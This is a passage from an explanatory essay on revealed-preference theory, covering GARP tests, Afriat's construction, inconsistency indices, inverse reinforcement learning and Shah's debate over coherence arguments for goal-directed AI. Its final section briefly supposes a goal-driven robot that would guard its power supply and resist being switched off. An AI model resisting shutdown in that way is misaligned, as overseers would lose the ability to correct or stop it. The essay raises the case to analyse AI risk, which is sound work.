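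The test also assumes that she can spend her change. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with goods that come only in whole units. In a version with the nurse, she has £3, a sack of rice costs £3 and a sack of beans costs £2. She likes them equally and has no use for the spare pound, so she may take the rice. When the prices are swapped, she takes the beans. These purchases violate GARP, yet a utility function equal to the number of sacks fits them. The problem disappears if she would like to spend the change on something else that is sold in any quantity.

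Checking a long list of purchases is practical, because the number of steps in a standard algorithm grows with the cube of the number of purchases, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025). The test needs only prices and purchases, so it applies to any agent that can spend a budget. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies it to AI models.

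### Building the function

Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that always increases with more goods fits it. He also proved that both are equivalent to the existence of numbers U_t and λ_t, one of each for every purchase, with every λ_t positive, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

U_s and U_t are the utilities of the baskets x_s and x_t. The product p_t·(x_s − x_t) is how much more x_s would have cost than x_t at the prices in week t, and it is negative if x_s would have cost less. We can think of λ_t as the value, in utility, of an extra pound in week t. The inequality limits how much better x_s can be than x_t. If x_s would have cost £1 more, it can be better by at most the value of a pound. If it would have cost £2 less, it must be worse by at least the value of two pounds.

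For the failing pair, the other basket would have cost £2 less each time, so the inequalities are U_2 ≤ U_1 − 2λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 − 2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

For the passing pair, the other basket would have cost £1 more each time. The inequalities are U_2 ≤ U_1 + λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 + λ_2, and we can satisfy them with U_1 = U_2 = 0 and λ_1 = λ_2 = 1. Afriat's construction then gives any basket x the smallest of the numbers U_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t), taken over all the observed purchases. For r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans, that is

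U(r, b) = min(r + 2b, 2r + b) − 10

Both of the nurse's purchases have a utility of 0. Every basket she could afford in week 1 has r + 2b ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 0. The same is true in week 2, because every basket she could afford then has 2r + b ≤ 10. So in each week, no basket she could afford had a higher utility than the one she bought. We have written down a utility function for someone who never stated one and may never have thought of one.

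### One function among many

The choice of U_1 = U_2 = 0 was arbitrary. Setting U_2 = 1 and leaving everything else unchanged also satisfies the inequalities and gives U(r, b) = min(r + 2b − 10, 2r + b − 9). This function fits the purchases just as well but ranks (3, 4) above (4, 3). Setting U_1 = 1 and U_2 = 0 reverses that ranking. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states the general point that when the purchases reveal no ranking of two baskets, preferences that fit the purchases can rank them either way.

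The three functions also give different predictions of what the nurse will buy next. Suppose both foods cost £1 a kilo and she has £7. The function that ranks her two old baskets equally predicts 3.5 kilos of each food. The one that ranks (3, 4) higher predicts that she will buy (3, 4) again, and the one that ranks (4, 3) higher predicts (4, 3).

However, the purchases limit what a consistent shopper could buy. If she bought more than 4 kilos of rice, her new basket would have cost less than £10 in week 1, so her choice of (4, 3) that week revealed that (4, 3) is strictly better. But (4, 3) now costs exactly £7, so choosing the new basket instead would reveal that it is at least as good, which is a contradiction. The same argument with (3, 4) rules out buying less than 3 kilos of rice. If she spends the whole £7 and remains consistent, she must buy between 3 and 4 kilos, and the three functions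 give the two ends and the middle of that range.

If she now has £20 to spend at the same prices, the function that ranks the old baskets equally still predicts that she will buy exactly 10 kilos of each. But she could not have afforded any £20 basket in either earlier week, so whichever one she buys will be consistent with her earlier choices. The exact prediction comes from the choice of function, and nothing she has done supports it.

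More data can narrow the possibilities. If she buys (3, 4) in a week when (4, 3) would have been cheaper, she prefers (3, 4). Kubler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) give conditions under which a finite number of observed purchases reveals the strict preference between any two baskets.

Some features of the function stay arbitrary however long we watch the nurse shop. Its numbers only rank the baskets. They do not measure how much better one basket is than another, whereas her 0.7 for the clinic did measure its value relative to her other two jobs. The function is also concave, which means that a mixture of two baskets is worth at least the average of their separate values. This does not show that the nurse likes variety, because Afriat's construction produces a concave function for any finite list of purchases that passes GARP.

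### Budgets that could catch a random shopper

Passing GARP is strong evidence of stable preferences only if an agent without them would probably have failed. The two weeks in the passing example are a poor test. Suppose the nurse chose her baskets at random, with every point on each week's budget line equally likely. In week 1 she can buy anything from 0 to 10 kilos of rice, spending the rest on beans. That basket would cost less than £10 at week 2 prices only if it contained less than 3⅓ kilos of rice, which has a probability of one third. The probability that her week 2 basket would cost less than £10 at week 1 prices is also one third. She violates GARP only if both happen, so she passes with probability 8/9.

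Repeating the budgets makes the test much harder to pass by chance. If she chooses at random for five weeks at each set of prices, she violates GARP if at least one purchase from each set falls in the wrong third of its budget line, and the probability that she passes drops to about a quarter. With ten weeks at each set of prices, it drops to about 3 per cent. Adding weeks in which only her income changes does not help, because the budget lines are then parallel and no basket on the higher line is affordable on the lower one, so she cannot fail however she chooses.

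Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, if the number of purchases is fixed and prices vary enough, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. A violation requires at least one basket that leans heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap in some other week. Someone who spreads money at random over many goods almost never buys such a basket, for the same reason that a hundred coin tosses almost never give ninety heads.

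Crawford and Tian ran simulations with price variation modelled on the grocery purchases of 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten purchases, random choices pass GARP more than 90 per cent of the time once there are nine goods. Even with fifty purchases, they pass 95 per cent of the time with twenty goods. Passing GARP is therefore very weak evidence that a supermarket shopper is maximising utility.

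One remedy is to assume that the goods fall into separate groups, so that how the nurse divides her money among grains does not depend on which vegetables she buys. Her choices must then pass the test within each group as well as overall. With 24 goods and ten purchases, random choice passes the ordinary test 99.96 per cent of the time, but at most about 7 per cent if the goods form six groups of four. A failure, however, may then mean only that the groups were wrong. Experimenters can instead choose the budgets themselves, but this does not always make the test stricter. Crawford and Tian tested a design in which each new budget line passes through the previous basket. With ten goods, random choice passed 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for budgets drawn at random.

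### What the agent believes

The nurse knows what she is getting when she buys rice. But when she doesn't know how an option will turn out, her choices depend on her beliefs as well as her desires, and different combinations of the two can fit the same choices. Her choice about the clinic, for example, can be explained in different ways depending on whether she expects to like the city.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by supplying the beliefs. If the nurse bets on a coin that she has examined and trusts, her stakes depend only on what she wants. The experimenter can also assume, as Savage did, that an outcome is worth the same to the nurse in all circumstances. Economists have developed tests like Afriat's for both situations. Dziewulski and colleagues cite one by Echenique and Saito that checks whether choices maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities when the observer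 doesn't know the probabilities.

People also choose badly because they have not looked carefully at their options, which may be reasonable if looking takes effort. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean have a version of revealed preference for such agents. It uses data on how often an agent chooses each option in each state of the world. The observer must know the state, even though the agent does not. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) relates this approach to classical revealed preference. All of these methods separate beliefs from desires by combining the choices with either an assumption about the agent or information about the situation.

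### Goals and errors

Afriat's method assumes that the agent chooses the best basket it can afford. In the failing pair of purchases, the nurse bought four kilos of whichever food was more expensive that week. If we drop the assumption, these purchases fit two explanations. She may want as much food as possible and be bad at arithmetic, or she may enjoy expensive food and have made no mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is general. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. In their model, a person has a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains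 the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer is given the whole policy and has to work out p and R.

No policy can rule out any reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. Such a pair fits everything the person does or ever would do.

That planner is rather artificial, but a simpler example shows the same problem. Suppose the reward function R gives the ward job 1, the clinic 0.7 and the present job 0. A nurse who maximises R takes the ward. A second nurse has the reward function −R, so the ward is worth −1, the clinic −0.7 and the present job 0, and she always picks the option with the lowest reward. She also takes the ward. If we withdraw the ward, both take the clinic. The first nurse always gets what she most wants and the second always gets what she least wants, but they act identically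 in every situation, so observing them for longer cannot tell us which is which.

A preference for simple explanations gives us little reason to reject the hypothesis that a person systematically defeats her own aims, strange as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner p and the reward function R. Turning p and R into their opposites takes only a few extra symbols, so the explanations of the two nurses are about equally simple. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. Another is that she wants only to perform, at each moment, exactly the action she performs, which makes her perfectly rational.

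They also argue that the true explanation of a human being is likely to be more complicated than these. It would have to include, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation was short. But the problem of the two nurses does not depend on the conjecture, because simplicity gives no basis for choosing between them as long as reversing the signs is easy to program.

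Nobody would believe that the nurse is minimising her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take our confidence about such cases as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observing behaviour. With enough of them, we can infer goals from behaviour, and researchers have tried several kinds.

The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each option's value. This rules out the nurse who minimises her reward, and it lets us infer the size of a preference from how often someone acts on it. It gives wrong answers when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone breaks her diet on nine evenings out of ten, the assumption implies that breaking it is worth about 2.2 units (ln 9)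 more to her than keeping it, even if she regrets it every time.

Owain Evans and his colleagues instead specified particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. This method can handle the dieter, but only if the specified biases include hers. Other researchers start with a planner close to noisy rationality and train it on examples where the reward is already known, so that it learns the agent's systematic errors. This requires another way to determine the reward in those examples.

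Asking people what they want relies on an assumption of the same kind. Speech is behaviour too, and the nurse's answers help only if we assume that she is usually sincere and usually knows what she wants. That is reasonable for a nurse, but it is much less clear what to assume about an agent with an unfamiliar mind, where we have no shared sense of what would count as a mistake.

### When the menu changes the option

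The nurse chooses jobs from a list of offers, not from a budget. Marcel Richter showed in 1966 that the no-cycles reasoning also works for lists. If she takes one job when another was on the list, she reveals that the job she took is at least as good. A utility-style ranking again requires that no cycle contain a strict preference. But the presence of one option on a list can change what it means to choose another, as it did with Maurice's holidays.

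Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that the idea of judging consistency from choices alone is "essentially confused". In his best-known example, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Adding an apple changes her choice from nothing to an apple that was already available, which violates Samuelson's weak axiom and most other consistency conditions. Yet she is not being inconsistent, since she likes apples but dislikes taking the last one.

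In Sen's other example, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes his beliefs about the acquaintance and makes tea at that house less attractive. Prices can also change beliefs. If the nurse treats a high price as a sign of quality, it makes sense for her to buy more of whichever food is more expensive, and the pair of purchases that fails the test then shows neither a mistake nor a taste for extravagance.

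Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to keep the revealed preference approach while accepting Sen's examples. They add a list of forbidden choices, each consisting of a menu and an option that a social norm excludes from that menu. A preference then fits the guest's choices if it ranks whatever she picks at least as high as everything she was permitted to pick. With the last apple forbidden, a preference for an apple over nothing fits both of her choices. In the tea case, they instead distinguish what is on the menu from what the person thinks will happen. He prefers tea in a house without drugs to staying at home, but prefers staying at home to tea in a house with them, and he learns from the offer of cocaine which kind of house it is.

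Both solutions recover a stable preference, but they rely on information that an observer could not get from the choices alone. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden choices that leaves at least one option on every menu. An observer who wrote the list after seeing the choices could forbid everything the guest did not take, and any behaviour would then fit a stable preference. To learn what the guest prefers, we need evidence of the norm against taking the last apple that does not come from the choices we are trying to explain.

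## Measuring how nearly an agent maximises utility

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, examined two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households and found that 396 failed GARP. So no utility function that increases with more goods fits those households' purchases exactly. But a household that fails by a few cents is much closer to maximising utility than one that fails by half its budget, and economists have devised several indices to measure the size of the failure.

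### Three indices of inconsistency

The nurse's failing purchases were 2 units of rice and 4 of beans when rice cost £1 a unit and beans £2, and 4 units of rice and 2 of beans when those prices were reversed. She spent £10 each week, and each time the other basket would have cost £8.

The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973, measures how far we have to shrink her budgets to remove the contradiction. We choose a number e between 0 and 1 and count x_t as at least as good as x_s only if p_t·x_s ≤ e × p_t·x_t, meaning that x_s would have cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent. If x_s would have cost strictly less than that, x_t counts as strictly better. With e = 1 this is the ordinary GARP test, and lowering e removes comparisons. Her purchases pass at every e below the CCEI and fail at every e above it. At e = 0.9 the shrunken budgets are £9, so each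 £8 basket still costs less than the budget and the cycle remains. At e = 0.8 the budgets are £8, exactly what the baskets cost, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference and she passes. Her CCEI is 0.8.

The money pump index measures how much a trader could make out of her. Suppose the two sets of prices alternate from week to week. A trader who knows her habits could buy (4, 2) for £8 in the weeks when she wants (2, 4), and sell it to her for £10 when the prices change. He could do the same with (2, 4). Over two weeks he makes £4 from the £20 she spends, so the index is 0.2. For a longer cycle of purchases x_1 to x_n, the formula is

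money pump index = Σ p_t·(x_t − x_{t+1}) / Σ p_t·x_t

where x_1 follows x_n. Echenique, Lee and Shum treat the trader as a fiction and take no position on whether markets contain such people.

The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the nurse's purchases that pass GARP together. Each of her two purchases passes alone, but they fail together, so the index is 0.5. It ignores the size of a contradiction, so a cycle worth a penny counts as much as one worth £4. But unlike the CCEI, it doesn't require shrinking a budget, which *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) gives as a reason for preferring it. We could therefore use it for the nurse's choices from lists of job offers, where there is no budget.

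Someone with many purchases may have many cycles, and researchers usually average the cycles' money pump indices. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which three purchases contain three cycles, with indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2 and an average of about 0.19. The 26 four-week periods in the grocery data allow about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, so Echenique, Lee and Shum checked only those with up to four purchases. Kader estimated the average over cycles of every length by random sampling and got nearly the same results.

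### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Researchers often say that someone with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20 per cent of her income. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste requires a goal she could have reached for less money. The goal cannot be her level of utility, since no utility function fits her choices. It could be to buy the same baskets for less, but the waste measured that way differs from the CCEI's figure. In his example, a shopper buys the basket (0.4, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 1) and the basket (1, 0) at prices (1, 0.5), spending 1 each time. Her CCEI is 0.8, yet buying each basket at the other's prices would have cost 1.3 in total instead of 2, a saving of 35 per cent.

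Polisson and Quah reply that the CCEI has an exact meaning if we hold utility fixed separately for each purchase. In each of the nurse's two failing purchases, she spent £10 on one basket when the other cost £8. Every utility function ranks one of these baskets at least as high as the other, so it implies that she wasted at least 20 per cent of her spending in at least one week. Some utility function also implies that she never wasted more than that. One is min(r + 2b, 2r + b), which is the function that fitted her consistent purchases with its constant removed. It gives both failing baskets a value of 8, and the cheapest way to reach 8 in either week costs £8.

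On this reading, it doesn't matter whether someone could have bought the same baskets more cheaply by buying each at the other's prices. Polisson and Quah describe someone who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). Swapping the baskets would cut the total cost from 10 to 8, but the person passes GARP and might want a bigger meal during a festival, when food is expensive. The money pump formula would give a positive number here too, so researchers apply it only to cycles that violate GARP. To rule out this kind of profit as well, a shopper would have to meet a stricter condition, under which an extra pound is worth the same to her every week. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) discusses both kinds of money pump and the kind of utility maximisation that corresponds to each.

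Polisson and Quah's definition is sound, but it does not justify the usual phrase about wasted income, because the shopper may overspend on only one purchase. It also does not specify what she is doing wrong. She may be unable to tell similar baskets apart, a possibility that Paweł Dziewulski has worked out formally.

### When the CCEI misleads

A shopper can fail GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. Suppose the nurse buys (2, 4) for £10 at prices (1, 2), when (4, 3) would also have cost £10. The next week she buys (4, 3) for £11 at prices (2, 1), when (2, 4) would have cost £8. Her first purchase reveals that (2, 4) is at least as good as (4, 3), and her second reveals that (4, 3) is strictly better, so she fails GARP. But if we shrink her first budget by any amount, she can no longer afford (4, 3) and the cycle disappears, so her CCEI is 1. Her money pump index is 3/21, or about 0.14, and we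 can keep only one of the two purchases without violating GARP. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases with a CCEI of 1 and a money pump index as close to 1 as we like.

This happens because the CCEI depends only on the weakest link in a cycle. A weak link may be a good reason for leniency. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a model in which an agent may choose any option whose utility is within some threshold of the best available. Purchases fit this model exactly when they contain no cycle made up entirely of strict preferences. The nurse's purchases with the exact tie fit the model, but her original failing pair does not.

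Comparing two people by their CCEIs is also risky. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who each switch between two sets of tastes. Under one set they spend nine tenths of their budget on the first good, and under the other they spend nine tenths on the second. Alice follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. At the example's prices, both have a CCEI of 0.8 and an average money pump of 0.3 over contradictory pairs. The Houtman–Maks index does separate them, because Alice's choices become consistent once one purchase is removed, while Bob's require removing five. In another of Echenique's examples, with four goods, the CCEI rises from about 0.42 to 0.5 as the two sets of tastes differ more.

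There is no natural threshold for a good score. Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", because it resembles a familiar level of statistical significance. Echenique recommends reporting several indices together, which seems right because they can easily give conflicting results.

### How consistent people are

The failures in the grocery data were common but small. The average money pump index was about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household that spent $213. The recorded prices contained errors, because the researchers used shelf prices and some shoppers had coupons. A statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent and the errors produced all the violations. The test was lenient by construction, but even when the researchers cut the assumed size of the errors to a fifth, only about 5 per cent of the violations were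 too large for errors to explain.

They also simulated households that divided their budgets among the goods at random. Only three or four of the 494 simulated households failed GARP, compared with 396 of the real ones. Random spending over many goods rarely produces a contradiction, as Crawford and Tian also found, so the difference surely doesn't mean that real households are less purposeful than random ones. The number of failures is therefore not very informative without a measure of their size.

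Experimenters avoid this problem by offering two goods and setting the prices themselves. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used such an experiment to study whether consistent choosers are also richer. They gave 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel 25 budgets each online. Each budget offered points in two accounts at different prices. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out one of its two accounts, with equal probability, at €0.25 a point. The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove a person's contradictions. The average was 5.1 percentage points lower for old participants than for young ones, and 3.3 points lower for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes.

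People whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. The association held under further controls, but it doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer.

Consistency also did not guarantee sensible choices. Someone who puts every point into the first account has a CCEI of 1, even if the second account is equally likely to pay out and its points cost half as much. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts and their prices swapped. Anyone who had bought more points in the more expensive account now had inconsistent choices, and the average CCEI fell to 0.733.

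If the CCEI measured a general ability to choose well, people who scored highly in an experiment should also score highly in a shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They compared the consistency of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months with that of 22 choices like those in the Dutch experiment. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated on all four measures used, which included the CCEI, the money pump index and the Houtman–Maks index. Among 302 other customers, scores were moderately correlated across experimental tasks involving risk, food and sharing money. A CCEI therefore seems to describe a person in a particular setting, and a forecaster should not assume that someone who chooses consistently between gambles will also shop consistently.

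### Approximate expected utility

GARP tests whether someone's choices fit some utility function over baskets, not whether they maximise expected utility. A person can therefore have a CCEI of 1 and still make the Allais choices. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) measure how far someone is from maximising expected utility with a concave utility function for money, where each extra pound adds no more utility than the last.

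Echenique, Imai and Saito's measure lets the agent's beliefs vary from choice to choice while the utility function stays the same. In the experiment with two accounts, the true odds are 1 to 1. For a given number e, the odds that a person acts on can lie anywhere between 1/(1 + e) and 1 + e, and can differ for each budget. The person's score, e*, is the smallest e that makes all the choices fit. A score of zero means the choices fit exactly, and a large enough e fits any set of choices.

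For example, suppose someone spends everything on the first account when its points cost twice as much as those in the second. Her choice maximises expected utility only if she thinks the first account is at least twice as likely to pay out, so e has to be at least 1. If her utility function is linear, an e of 1 is enough.

The researchers could instead have let the prices vary, as if she misread them, or multiplied the utility of money in each account by a varying factor. They prove that all three methods give the same e*. The reason is that a maximiser who buys points in both accounts does so until

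(μ₁ × u′(x₁)) / (μ₂ × u′(x₂)) = p₁ / p₂

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the probabilities of the accounts and u′ is the value of one more point. Doubling μ₁, doubling the utility of points in the first account and halving their price all affect this balance in the same way. The score therefore cannot reveal whether someone misjudges the odds, misreads the prices or has changing tastes.

Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to 3,724 participants in the Dutch experiment and two similar American ones. Only five people fitted expected utility exactly. The median e* ranged from about 2.1 to 2.7 across the experiments. A score of 2.5 means at least one choice fits expected utility only if the person acted on odds of 3.5 to 1, treating an even chance as a 78 per cent chance. Like the CCEI, e* depends on the worst choices, but leaving out one or two choices per person did not change the general pattern.

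The CCEI shrinks budgets but keeps relative prices the same, whereas e* changes relative prices. The two scores were only weakly correlated (−0.11 to −0.35). The correlations are negative because a high CCEI and a low e* both indicate consistency. Anyone with an e* of 0 has a CCEI of 1, but among people with a CCEI of 1, e* varied as much as it did among everyone else. Many of these people bought more points in the more expensive account at least once, which an expected-utility maximiser would never do when both accounts are equally likely to pay out. A near-perfect CCEI is therefore little reason to rely on expected utility when predicting choices between gambles.

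*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* compares e* with a version of the CCEI for expected utility. This version shrinks budgets until the choices are consistent with maximising expected utility, and it doesn't require a concave utility function. The two measures are strongly correlated, but they lead to different conclusions about many participants. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) extends the budget-shrinking approach to bets whose probabilities people don't fully know.

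### Noisy choices around stable values

These indices treat inconsistency as a departure from a fixed rule. Random utility models instead assume that the agent's utilities themselves vary. If the nurse chooses the ward over the clinic on most days but not all, the value she places on each job may fluctuate around a stable average.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind. Each time the nurse compares A and B, she draws a value for A from a normal distribution with mean μ_A and variance σ_A², independently draws a value for B in the same way, and chooses the higher. The difference between the two values is then normal too, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B². She chooses A whenever the difference is positive, so

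P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent.

Choice frequencies could refute the model's predictions. Suppose she also chooses B over C 84 per cent of the time, and C's variance is also 0.5. The gap between the average utilities of A and C must then be 2, so she should choose A over C about 98 per cent of the time. If she makes each of the three comparisons once, with fresh draws each time, the probability that her choices form a cycle is about 4 per cent. On those occasions she would fail a pass-or-fail test of consistency, even though the average utilities had not changed.

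Thurstone's numbers measure each gap relative to the noise, since doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the probabilities unchanged. They need not agree with utilities from lotteries. If the nurse's 0.7 for the clinic also determined how often she wavered, and all three jobs were equally noisy, the Thurstone gap between the clinic and her present job should be seven thirds of the gap between the ward and the clinic, which an experiment could test.

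Without an assumption about the shape of the noise, a random utility model can fit a wide range of behaviour. *Random Utility Models in the Consumption-Budget Setting* (2026) splits budget lines into segments where they cross, and defines a type of shopper by the segment it picks from each line. A type is rational if its picks contain no revealed preference cycle, and a random utility model is a mixture of rational types. For the nurse's two budgets, the only irrational type buys less than 3⅓ kilos of rice in week 1 and less than 3⅓ kilos of beans in week 2. If 70 per cent of shoppers bought that little rice and 50 per cent that little beans, at least 20 per cent must have done both, so no mixture of rational types fits. But if everyone chose at random along the budget lines, the shares would be one third each and a mixture of rational types would fit perfectly, so with these budgets pure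 noise cannot be distinguished from a variety of stable tastes.

### What an approximate utility function guarantees

An approximate utility function can guide decisions well if its errors are small everywhere. Suppose an adviser chooses a job for the nurse, using an estimate û of her true utility function u. The estimate is within δ of u for every job, and the adviser picks a job, a, whose estimated utility is within ε of the highest available. Let b be the job that is really best for her. Then

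u(a) ≥ û(a) − δ ≥ û(b) − ε − δ ≥ u(b) − ε − 2δ

The first step holds because û(a) exceeds a's true utility by at most δ, the second because the adviser comes within ε of the maximum, and the third because û(b) falls short of b's true utility by at most δ. The nurse therefore loses at most ε + 2δ. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, she loses at most 0.12, so the adviser cannot send her to the clinic, worth 0.7, when the ward, worth 1, is available.

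The loss can be as large as the bound allows. If û underrates a job worth 1 as 0.95 and overrates one worth 0.88 as 0.93, the adviser may pick the second and leave her 0.12 worse off. The bound also covers gambles, because if û is within δ of u on every outcome, their expected values are within δ of each other on every lottery over those outcomes. The bound would mean little for the numbers in Afriat's construction, because they only rank baskets and we could stretch or shrink them to make any error look large or small.

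The guarantee requires û to be accurate to within δ for every job the adviser considers. Suppose the adviser fitted û to jobs the nurse already knows, where it is accurate to within 0.05, and then searches thousands of advertisements. One is for a firm about to collapse, which would leave her unemployed, with a utility of −4. Nothing like it was among the familiar jobs, and û gives it 1.2. The adviser maximises û perfectly and picks this job over the ward, so the nurse loses 5 instead of at most 0.1. The bound still holds if δ covers all the advertised jobs, but δ is then at least 5.2, so the bound on her loss is at least 10.4. A small average error doesn't prevent this mistake. If û were exactly right about 999 jobs and wrong only about this one, its average error would be about 0.005, and the adviser would still choose the collapsing firm as long as no other job scored above 1.2.

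Searching more widely can make this worse, because the highest score tends to go to an option that û overrates. Suppose every unfamiliar job is worth 0.5 to the nurse, and û's errors on them are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate averages about 1.3 among ten such jobs and about 2.1 among a thousand. The job the adviser picks is still worth only 0.5, and the nurse gives up a ward job worth 1 to take it. If the adviser considers only familiar jobs, the original bound applies again, but only relative to the best familiar job, and the nurse misses anything better outside that list.

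## When a utility description says something and when it is empty

If we can redescribe the outcomes after watching the nurse, some utility function will fit whatever she does, so calling her a utility maximiser may tell us nothing about her.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against coherence arguments, which hold that capable agents will act as expected-utility maximisers because otherwise they would lose things they value. Some people infer from such arguments that a very capable AI must pursue goals, perhaps at our expense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply by Ronny Fernandez, sets out Shah's objection like this:

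1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So an agent's behaviour can maximise some utility function without being goal-directed.

Goal-directed behaviour steers towards certain outcomes across many circumstances, as a chess program steers towards checkmate against many different opponents.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah supports the first premise with a construction. Let a history h be everything that has happened up to some moment, and let the agent's policy determine which action a it takes after each history. Then define

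U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows its policy for ten steps collects 10, while one that departs from it at three of those steps collects 7. The agent's own policy therefore scores highest, whatever it is. The construction needs a small repair for agents that can end their own existence. If the policy is to switch off at step 3, the agent collects only 3, and by refusing it would lose one point but could collect more later. Giving 0 to every step after the first departure removes the incentive to refuse.

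Shah's main example for the second premise is a robot that twitches at random because a random number generator controls its motors. Suppose it twitches left or right every second, and the first three twitches are left, right and right. A utility function that assigns 1 to each of those twitches at the moment it happened, and 0 to anything else, gives this sequence a total of 3 and the other seven possible sequences at most 2. If the generator had produced different numbers, we would have written a different function. If the robot breaks down in the fourth second, we also assign 1 to breaking down at that moment.

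The random robot does not want to twitch, because it does nothing to make sure it can keep twitching. A robot that maximised its lifetime number of twitches would move the same way for a while, but it might also guard its power supply and resist being switched off, and Shah agrees that it would be dangerous.

Both premises are true and the conclusion follows. Capable agents could still pursue goals for some other reason, and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that incoherent agents are under pressure to change.

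The philosopher James Dreier had earlier found the same problem in choices between ordinary options. Suppose the nurse takes job A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday. Her choices form a cycle if each job counts as the same option every day. If we count each day's offers separately, there are six options, and a function that assigns 1 to the three she took and 0 to the three she refused fits everything she did. If we divide options this finely, no behaviour could reveal intransitive preferences. Dreier's remedy is to ask her whether the day made any difference. If it made none, her preferences are intransitive. That seems reasonable for a nurse, but it relies on evidence beyond her choices, and we cannot ask the robot.

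### Fixing what counts as an outcome

A natural reply to Shah is that utility should depend only on the state of the world at a given time, not on what the agent did to get there. Suppose the robot's twitches move an arm to the left or the right. An agent that valued the left position more would go there and stay. The chance that a random robot ends each of 20 seconds in the same position is 1 in 524,288, so we would almost certainly discover that it prefers neither. A function that gives both positions the same number still fits, but it would fit any movement. We have to exclude it, just as Afriat's test excludes a function that gives every basket the same number.

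The restriction is easy to evade. If a camera records the twitches, the recording is part of the state of the world, and Shah's construction works again. The restriction also rules out things people care about. The mother with one treat wants her children to have had a fair toss, and someone who keeps a promise cares about what happened last week. Shah adds that nothing in the mathematics requires an agent's preferences to be about states of the world. There may be good reasons to expect such preferences in some agents, for example because people will train AI systems to bring about particular results, but those reasons come from facts about people and training, not from the mathematics.

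We could also ask what the agent would have done in other situations. This answers Dreier's version of the objection quite well. If we knew what the nurse would have chosen on Monday from each of the three pairs of jobs, we could not explain away the cycle by saying that the day had changed. But she might still regard "B when I could have had A" as a different option from "B when I could have had C", as Maurice did with his holidays.

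We can swap the robot's wires so that the signal for left moves the arm right. An agent that wanted the arm on the left, and noticed the change, would start sending the other signal. The robot, given the same random numbers, sends the same signals as before, which shows that the arm's position doesn't affect them. But this does not refute Shah's function, which already assigns a number to every action after every possible history. Counterfactual behaviour can test only a function over outcomes we have specified, such as positions of the arm. Shah has granted that utility maximisation has content when we know an agent's counterfactual behaviour. He objects to arguments that assume only that an AI is intelligent, without examining how a particular system would behave.

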